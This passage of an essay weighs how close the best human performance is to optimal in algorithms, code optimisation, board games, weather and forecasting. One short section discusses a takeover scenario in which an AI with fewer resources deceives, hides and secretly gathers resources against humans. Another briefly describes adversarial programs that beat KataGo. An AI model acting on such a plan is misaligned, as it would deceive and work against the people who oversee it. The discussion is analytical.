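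The practical results are much better than that formula suggests. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found the shortest possible route through as many as 85,900 cities, since real maps are rarely as hard as the worst case. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which is equivalent to less than five extra kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre journey.

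Even when nobody has found the shortest tour, we can put a limit on how much longer a given tour is. To do this, we solve an easier problem whose answer can't be longer than the shortest tour. For instance, if we delete one leg of any tour, the remaining roads still connect all the cities. The shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which a computer can find quickly, is therefore shorter than any tour. If that network is 900 kilometres long and the salesman has a tour of 1,000, the shortest tour is between 900 and 1,000 kilometres long. More sophisticated versions of this method narrow the range to a fraction of a per cent.

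The sceptic in the 2023 exchange cited this problem as a case where a perfect solver would gain almost nothing over existing programs. That is right for the task as stated, but cities on a map are a favourable case. Computer scientists have proved that if the salesman instead wants to minimise air fares, and a direct flight can cost any amount more than two short hops, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed percentage of the optimum unless a fast exact method also exists. On the hardest lists of fares, both people and machines might remain far from the best answer.

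A delivery company wants to deliver parcels cheaply, which is a broader goal than finding a short route through a fixed list of addresses. It could also cut costs by moving its depot, predicting who will be at home, or persuading customers to collect parcels from lockers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a similar example of a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a human worker until the owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor. We can't infer how much cheaper deliveries could become from the fact that route planning has a headroom of less than 0.05%.

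### How common small headroom is

Sorting and route planning may not be typical, because they are famous partly for how well people have solved them. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to list a broader sample of algorithms, which are step-by-step methods of calculation. Their list has 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the input. The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

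Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These averages smooth out a few huge jumps, typically from a method whose running time grows exponentially to one that remains practical for large inputs. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items and by 28% a year for inputs of a billion.

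A family that has stopped improving may still have room to improve. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of the stagnant families had reached their mathematical optimum, while others had received little attention or remained too hard for problems of the size considered. They did not work out how many families fell into each group. They also counted a change from one exponential method to another as no effective progress, because both are too slow for large inputs. By that rule, the travelling salesman problem has seen no progress, although programs can get within 0.05 per cent of the best answer for nearly two million places.

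Great progress in the past does not mean that there is more to come. One family in the sample deals with finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about *n*³ steps. By 1982 Jay Kadane had found one that takes about *n*, a trillionfold reduction for a list of a million numbers. Progress by this measure then stopped, because any method must at least read all the numbers.

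The sample has biases in both directions. Textbook authors probably favour problems on which researchers have found something worth teaching, which would make progress look more common than it is. But Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods and did not count gains from using less memory or sharing the work among many processors, so they missed much of what makes software faster in practice.

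Open problems in mathematics are a different sample, because researchers have used an AI system to try to beat the best human results on them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Most of them required finding a mathematical object with the best possible score, such as the densest packing of a set of shapes.

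For each problem, the team supplied a program that scored solutions. A language model then altered the highest-scoring programs so far, the scorer tested the new versions, and the cycle repeated. Most of these programs searched for a solution within a fixed time rather than describing one directly, so one slow request to the language model could start a quick search through millions of candidates.

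AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. We can't conclude from this that mathematicians were already near the optimum on nearly all of them, as the individual problems show.

One problem that fits the pattern is to find a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. The points come from a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite side. For certain primes, AlphaEvolve found a set with ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points. The formula for the best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement was slight. When *p* is 101, the new set has 266,501 points. Mathematicians had proved that any such set needs at least 260,145, so no set can be more than about 2.4% smaller than the new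 one.

In another problem, mathematicians had shown only that the answer, a constant, lies between 1.28 and 1.50992. The upper figure comes from examples, and better examples lower it. Mathematicians once conjectured that the best known value, π/2 (about 1.571), was the best possible, until a computer search found a smaller one. AlphaEvolve then got below 1.50992 using only a few dollars' worth of requests to a cheap language model. The proved lower limit would still allow the figure to fall by up to 15%.

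On a related problem about sets on a two-dimensional grid, AlphaEvolve without hints found only constructions much worse than the best in the literature. The researchers then told it that a set of the better size was possible, but not how to build one, and it soon found several. A capable system's failure to beat a record is therefore weak evidence that the record is optimal, because the system may not have searched for anything better.

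The study also compared a cheap language model with a more capable one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. The more capable model's advantage depended on the difficulty of the problem. On the problem about the constant, the cheap model needed about twice as many requests to do as well, so it still cost less overall. On the harder grid problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

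This sample isn't random either, because the team mostly chose problems that suited AlphaEvolve. Some were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result. The team attempted a few only briefly, and they got much better results when an expert in the subject wrote the instructions. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics and probably the wrong tool where progress needed deep new ideas. That conclusion applies to one system in 2025. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists later results of other kinds, including a solution to a longstanding problem about routes through networks, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth found with the help of the language model Claude Opus 4.6.

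Neither study gives the share of tasks on which people are close to the optimum. Calculating it would require a representative sample of tasks and a proved bound for each, and most tasks have no known bound tight enough to be useful.

### How much faster code can become

In the sceptic's invented example, an AI system could write code that runs at most 11% faster than the best human code. Much larger speed-ups are easy to find, provided that the starting point isn't the best human code. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that better software, algorithms and hardware design would have to replace shrinking transistors as the main source of faster computing. They also described the likely gains as uneven, sporadic and subject to diminishing returns.

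In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Xuhao Chen (2025) shows how large they can be. The task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a machine with 18 processor cores. Chen starts with a few lines of Python, a convenient but slow programming language, and improves them in stages.

| Version | Time in seconds | Speed compared with Python | Share of the machine's peak speed |
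| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| C, a faster language | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler told to optimise | 55 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Work shared among all cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Grids split into small blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Several numbers handled at once | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Further tuning by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
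| Intel's professional library | 0.41 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

The machine can perform at most 836 billion arithmetic operations per second, and the standard method of multiplication needs about 137 billion, so it takes at least 0.16 seconds. The Python program could therefore become about 128,000 times faster, but Intel's library only about 2.5 times faster. Chen warns that matrix multiplication is an exception, and that most programs start out better and have less room to improve.

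That limit of 0.16 seconds also depends on a rule, in this case using the standard method. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered how to multiply two grids by splitting each into four blocks and multiplying blocks seven times instead of eight. Doing the same within each block saves more multiplications. For grids with *N* rows, the number of steps grows roughly as *N*^2.37 with the best known methods, compared with *N*³ with the standard method. Any method needs at least *N*² steps just to write down the answer.

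Nobody knows where the optimum lies between those two exponents. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) calls the theoretical gains of recent decades fairly modest. Sherry and Thompson write that, as far as they know, nobody has ever used the methods with the lowest exponents, because they would help only on impractically large grids.

Applying Strassen's trick twice multiplies grids with four rows in 49 multiplications. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 using complex numbers, a 2% improvement on a human result that had stood for 56 years. In principle, the saving grows with the size of the grid, because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. On a grid with 4,096 rows, it could do this at six levels and save about 12% of the multiplications.

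Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model it develops. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

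These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code left for improvement, and that real training runs would speed up less. It considers the comparisons between models and with the human researcher more informative than the figure of 52.

If the figures are right, much faster code was possible than a person would write in one working day. The best possible speedup is at least 52, because Claude Mythos Preview reached that, and it is 13 times the researcher's result. But the sceptic was talking about the best human code, which one researcher is unlikely to have written in a day. The report gives no figure for what a team of specialists could have achieved in a month. In the matrix example, the first few changes made the program 118 times faster than the original, but it was still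 more than 400 times slower than Intel's library.

A better test of the sceptic's claim would start from code that specialists had been improving for years. Google DeepMind reported something close to this in 2025, again about its own system. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications in one heavily used part of the code that trains the company's Gemini models. That part ran 23% faster, which cut training time by about 1%. This 23% gain is much closer to the sceptic's invented figure than to Anthropic's 52 times, but it is only what one system found in 2025, and the hardware may allow a much larger gain.

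## How far the best human play is from perfect play

Board games have exact rules, so each has a best possible result, and players have recorded their games for centuries. We can compare the best humans with perfect play in a few games, and with much stronger machines in several others.

### Solved games

Solving a game means proving what happens if neither side makes a mistake. A weak solution also provides a strategy that secures this result from the starting position, while a strong solution gives the right move in every legal position. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) weakly solves chess on a five-by-five board. It gives a strategy for each side that guarantees at least a draw, so the game is a draw with perfect play. The proof is short enough for a person to check.

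Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team took from 1989 to 2007 to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already very close to perfect. He lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, and when he played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Chinook was not yet perfect, but even a perfect player could hardly have scored much better than a draw against Tinsley.

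Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board, has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced a computer proof that it is also a draw with perfect play. The proof is a weak solution, published as a preprint, and depends on a huge search having run without errors. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) still says Othello has no known perfect strategy, but it cites only the 2007 checkers paper for this, so it is not evidence against Takizawa's proof.

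If Takizawa is right, Othello, like checkers, is a draw under perfect play. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none. A perfect player would have at least drawn each game, so Murakami had a lot of room to improve, while Tinsley had little in checkers.

Nine Men's Morris, an old game of lining up three pieces, is a draw with perfect play, but as in tic-tac-toe, a player can do better than a draw against opponents who make mistakes. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that never gives up the draw but chooses, among the drawing moves, those that lead to positions where the opponent will find it hard to avoid losing. When it aimed for one family of drawn endings, its opponents almost always made a mistake on the way there and lost. A program that picked any drawing move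 would also play perfectly but would win less often.

### Why ratings run out

Chess and Go are too large for anyone to have solved, so researchers have to compare players with each other. In the Elo system, the exact formula for a lead of *d* points, with a draw counted as half a win, is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

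Elo ratings describe results between players, and they stop being informative when most games are drawn. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. Suppose a strong program draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect player then averages 0.55 points per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 35 points. If the program improves until it draws 95% of the games, the lead falls to about 17 points. No opponent could be rated hundreds of points above the program on the basis of their games alone.

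The two players might still differ greatly in difficult positions, but a normal game rarely shows this because both can hold a draw. Organisers of computer chess tournaments therefore make the programs start from unbalanced positions. Similarly, in games between people and machines, the stronger side can give up a pawn or a piece, and the size of the handicap that produces an even score measures the gap between them.

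### Chess with pieces missing

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess programmer, has worked on handicap matches for almost twenty years. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* he recalls that in 2007 he wanted the program Rybka to give a grandmaster "pawn and move", meaning that it played Black without one of its pawns. Rybka drew an eight-game match on those terms in 2008. Playing without a knight was still far too large a handicap, and Rybka lost all four games it played that way against a player below grandmaster level.

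The most recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers trained versions of it to start the game without one of their pieces, and Kaufman runs these on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of two early matches. Kaufman reported the result against Benjamin, a former United States champion, in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In the table, 3+2 means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

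| Date | Opponent | Leela gave up | Time | Leela's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| From February 2025 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 44½–14½ |
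| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, none a grandmaster | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| By March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The human victory in the last row was unusual, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) shows. The first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried at 3+1, and only Xiong succeeded, after finishing the first day behind. The next best player scored 25–32.

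Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a blitz match 14–2 to the chess engine Leela, which started without a knight. He expected to do much better when Leela started without a rook, but he lost that match too, 9½–4½, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

People do much better with more time. In the Jerusalem event, Leela performed like a player rated 2321, compared with 2909 in the blitz games where it gave up a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that an even match at slow speeds would need a human rated about 2400 if Leela gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight. The knight estimate is uncertain because the event had only two games at those odds. The players' strength is also hard to judge, because most were between 12 and 23 and may have been stronger than their official ratings.

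Even so, the games show that a master with an extra rook has little room for error. According to a check with another chess program, nobody beat Leela with accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Typically the human made one serious mistake that brought the game close to level, then lost through smaller ones.

### Checking the figure of 2.4 pawns

The essayist Scott Alexander uses chess handicaps to guess how far AI forecasters might surpass human ones. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he writes that when computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead, and that the handicap needed has since risen to 2.4 pawns. He concludes that the best humans are at least 2.4 pawns from perfect play. He gives no source for this figure, and it matches none of the results in the table.

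The figure is plausible for slow games. In Leela Chess Zero's report on the Jerusalem event, Kaufman values a missing knight at about 3 pawns and a rook at about 4 or perhaps slightly more, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. For a slow match to be even, the handicap would therefore need to be about 4 pawns against a player rated 2400 and about 3 against one rated 2600. Extending the line through these two estimates to 2840, roughly the rating of the world's best player, gives 1.8 pawns. The calculation is crude, but the result is close to Alexander's number.

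In blitz the gap is over 4 pawns, since Leela beats most elite grandmasters after giving up a rook. In games of one minute a side, it may be about 8 pawns. Kaufman told the forum that since an upgrade in November 2024, the version of Leela that gives up a queen had won 338 of these one-minute games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings over 3000. Leela had been winning regularly with this handicap in one-minute games, though not against strong players with hours to think, when the language model Fable, as Alexander reports, seemed convinced that no program could ever win after giving up a queen.

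These handicaps depend on how well Leela exploits human mistakes as well as on how close it is to perfect play. Kaufman (2025) explains that if Leela searches too deeply from a position without a knight, it finds a refutation of every plan and picks the move that would survive longest against another computer, which may be easy for a person to answer. With a shallower search, it is more likely to set problems that a perfect opponent would solve but a grandmaster often won't. The volunteers therefore limited it to 20,000 positions per move (later 30,000) when it gave up a knight, and to 800 when it gave up a queen. Blass objected that a proper search would estimate how likely the human was to find each reply. Kaufman agreed, but nobody had yet found a method that worked better in these games.

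Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and most of their games were at the same speed. Leela's score when playing without a knight rose from 30% in the first match to 68% in the second, a gain of nearly 280 Elo points in nine months. The samples are small, but the main change to Leela was a network trained specifically for these games. Much of the improvement probably came from exploiting human mistakes better, rather than from playing closer to perfectly. A handicap therefore measures how much the best humans give away against a particular opponent. They might give away more against a better one, so the handicap is only a lower limit on how far they are from perfect play.

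### How many stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so differences in strength can be measured in stones. In the 2023 exchange, the sceptic wrote that the program KataGo was about nine stones stronger than humans and guessed that a perfect player might be at eleven. The sceptic took this to mean that the advantage from intelligence was levelling off.

Nine stones is much too high an estimate for the best professionals and is closer to the gap between KataGo and a strong club player. Before strong programs existed, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and won. Lee Sedol, a former world champion, received two stones in two of his games against HanDol in 2019 and won one of them. Those few games suggest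 a gap of two or three stones, although programs have improved since.

KataGo estimates that fair compensation for moving second is about seven points of territory, which makes an extra move at the start worth about 14. If every handicap stone were worth the same, a nine-stone handicap would be worth about 120 points on a board with only 361 places to play.

Nobody has measured the distance from KataGo to perfect play. New versions kept beating older ones for years, so the older ones were clearly not at the limit, but we can't work out from those wins how many stones remain. Even if the sceptic's figures were right, they would give little support to the premise that humans are near the optimum, because humans would be eleven stones away from it and machines would already have crossed most of that wide gap.

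There is also direct evidence that strong Go programs are far from perfect in some positions. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. Amateurs could beat this program at ordinary Go, yet it won most of its games against KataGo. An amateur then learned its method and used it to defeat leading programs without a computer's help during play. KataGo lost positions that it had rated as almost certain wins, which a perfect player would never do. Developers trained later versions to resist the attack, but researchers found new ways to beat them. Two or three stones may still be a fair estimate of KataGo's lead over professionals in normal games, but its play is not close to optimal everywhere.

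### How long programs stayed at human level

The respondent in the 2023 exchange cited Go as a game that programs had mastered quickly despite diminishing returns. The example came from an interview in which Yudkowsky recalled that AlphaGo Zero or its successor AlphaZero had been equivalent to a human Go player for about 30 minutes, though he said he had forgotten the details.

The AlphaGo Zero paper, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, describes a program that improved more slowly. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basic ideas of the game, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none.

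Going from beginner to better than the best human took about a day and a half. Going from ordinary professional to world champion must have taken less time, but the paper doesn't support a figure of 30 minutes. AlphaZero took about 30 hours to pass the same version of AlphaGo. At chess, it overtook one of the strongest programs after four hours of training, so it may have crossed the range of human experts in well under an hour.

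The respondent's broader point still holds after the correction, because 36 hours is very short. But that figure covers only training, during which AlphaGo Zero used a great deal of hardware and played 4.9 million games against itself. It excludes the years researchers spent learning how to build the program. The handicap between programs and professionals is a better measure of the field's progress. In 2012 the program Zen beat the veteran professional Takemiya Masaki after receiving four stones. Less than six years later, Fine Art could beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones. That is a change of six stones, although Takemiya was past his best.

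Programs took much longer to cross the human range in chess. A program could compete with ordinary club players by the late 1960s, but Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. Both games have a limit on how well they can be played, and the best humans turned out to be well below it in both. Yet the crossing took about thirty years in chess and only a few in the other game, so we can infer little about how long a crossing will take from the fact that a limit exists.

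### Reaching perfect play in Hex

Chess and Go programs have not reached a proven optimum, but programs for smaller games have. Andy Jones studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex games never end in a draw, so ratings can keep separating players by skill until one plays perfectly.

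Jones trained programs by the same general method as AlphaZero, on boards from three to nine cells wide, and measured how far they fell short of perfect play. Once a program had enough computing power to start learning a board, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points until the program was close to perfect, and then the gains stopped. Each extra row multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by roughly seven.

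The limit therefore depended on the size of the board and was unrelated to human ability. As with the robot in the orchard, steady gains did not show where they would end. Jones could predict the end because he had already trained programs on smaller boards. If the pattern held beyond nine cells, perfect play on a board 13 cells wide would take 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much computing power as on a board nine cells wide. People usually play on boards at least 11 cells wide, which nobody has solved. Most useful work has no series of smaller versions for which the best possible performance is known.

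### When extra material beats skill

The sceptic also used handicap stones to argue that humans with a large enough advantage in resources could win a conflict with an infinitely intelligent AI system. The principle is correct for games. A player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves, however intelligent the opponent, and a beginner can learn how. Time is also a resource, which is why Benjamin, with an hour for each game, did so much better than Caruana did with three minutes.

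It is harder to know in advance how large an advantage is enough. In March 2024, an extra knight was enough for Navara to win his blitz match comfortably. By December, it was no longer enough for Liang, who was just as strong and played under the same rules. Similarly, an ordinary engine that expects perfect replies may lose to an amateur who starts with an extra piece, while one trained to exploit human mistakes wins.

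Chess also forces the side with fewer resources to fight directly. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay about an experiment with such handicaps, points out that a cleverer side with fewer resources would normally avoid a direct fight. It could make alliances, deceive its opponent, hide, or gather resources in secret until the sides were more equal. A chess player who starts without a knight can do none of these things.

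This objection weakens the comparison but doesn't reverse it. Hiding and gathering resources take time, and the stronger side may notice and respond. The sceptic's argument assumes that the humans keep their advantage while the AI system tries to reduce it. Handicap games can't test that assumption because their rules fix what each side has at the start.

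## Tasks limited by chance: weather, forecasting and persuasion

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board and nothing on it happens by chance. Weather forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere, so even their best forecasts will sometimes be wrong. Anyone who tries to predict an election or change a stranger's mind also has incomplete information and will sometimes fail. Two prominent writers on AI predicted in 2025 that machines would gain little over trained people at forecasting and persuasion for this reason. By late 2026 there were results to compare with their prediction.

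### Randomness and ignorance

Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor given the available information. Forecasters who state probabilities usually measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has probability *p*, given everything a forecaster could know today. Someone who forecasts *q* will have an average score of

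*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's mistake. If *p* is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22.

The error due to chance is so much larger than the error due to lack of skill that real differences in skill barely show in the scores. On fifty independent questions about events that each have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 60% has about a 22% chance of beating a perfect forecaster, who always says 70%. This happens if 32 or fewer of the events occur.

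*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes uncertainty that further observation can resolve from uncertainty about how the future will unfold. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its orbit already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements resolved the doubt. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, more observations are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the same way.

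The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the two cases differ only in degree. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put each chance at 0% or 100%, and a fact that forecasters don't know, such as a leader's secret plan, could greatly change the estimate for war too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. They can't all be right, so at least some of them could improve just by thinking better about evidence already public.

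Nobody can measure irreducible error directly. A forecaster's record shows only that the irreducible error is no larger than that forecaster's own average error.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson base their case for low ceilings mainly on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error of size *e* doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *E* that makes the forecast useless after

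*T* = *d* log₂(*E*/*e*)

If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely keeps a forecast useful for about 20 more days, because errors take about ten doublings (log₂ 1000) to grow 1,000-fold. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Heninger and Johnson conclude that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns. Here the logarithm follows from the way errors grow, whereas the sceptic in the 2023 exchange assumed one because test scores had followed that pattern.

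The 20 days depend on how quickly errors double. If they doubled every day, the same improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by ten days, and if they doubled every five days, by fifty. The initial error also can't shrink to zero, because instruments have finite precision and quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Once that uncertainty has grown large enough to affect the forecast, a forecaster can't recover the lost information, however intelligent it is.

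Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Old weather records show how often it rains in Paris on a July afternoon, even though nobody can say today whether it will rain on a given afternoon next July. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but they warn that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

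They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is a better argument against precise control of one person than against persuasion in general. A campaigner addressing a million voters can win by shifting average opinion, without knowing how any particular voter will react.

### Testing the two-week limit on weather forecasts

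Meteorologists have long thought that nobody could usefully forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit is firmer than the formula above implies. Errors in the smallest swirls of air grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. As in Walsh's example of shrinking improvements, the total gain may never exceed a fixed amount. Later simulations gave limits of about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days in the tropics.

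Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They chose 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

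The error in ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Extending the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the starting times produced forecasts that stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days. At 33 days, they were still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting conditions exist from which a forecast can stay accurate for about a month. If small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no such starting conditions should exist.

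But the changes may have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so we can't tell from a good fit to known weather whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if both models' forecasts improved. This narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%, which suggests that part of the correction may be genuine.

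Such models are also an imperfect test of Lorenz's argument. His limit depends on very small errors growing rapidly at first, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four AI weather models struggled to reproduce this growth. Vonich and Hakim respond that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, and that small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. They could be right, but a model tuned to match a known month may match it for the wrong reasons.

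The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it used to seem, though nobody has shown how to forecast beyond it in practice. Even for weather, the standard example of a task limited by chaos, researchers' estimates of the limit still differ by more than a factor of two.

### Predicting how lives turn out

People's lives are also hard to predict, although nobody has a theory like Lorenz's to explain why. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition based on the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering the years up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

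The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

Part of the other 80% or 95% may have come from limited data rather than chance. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, which is very few for so many variables, and a survey can miss the event that changes a child's life. Several of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that both problems contributed to the errors.

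### The prediction of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where speed of calculation matters a great deal. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks of this kind. In many others, they argue, irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They name two areas and make a prediction about each:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
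- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making the predictions precise takes care, and they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses. For example, forecasters are often miscalibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give don't match how often the events happen, and persuaders run out of patience.

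The AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to advance much faster, agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at human level. It points out that people differ greatly in skill and that the best methods keep changing. An observer might have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020, and would have been too low each time.

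Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This suggests how much room there was above ordinary forecasting ability.

This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current record is unbeatable. It is weaker evidence that much room for improvement remains, because each new record leaves less of it. The reply compares placing the limit at the best human level to concluding that the speed of light must be 25 miles an hour because the fastest person runs at that speed. But unlike a runner's limit, which depends on the runner's body, much of a forecaster's limit depends on the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this, saying that there may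 not be very much room for improvement in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

Neither side had measured the limit or offered a calculation to show whether it was near human performance, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, or far above it, as their critics argued.

### How much room forecasting has

A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues came closest to measuring this. According to Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, it compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for new films' box-office revenue. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already be close to the best possible, with most of the remaining error due to chance.

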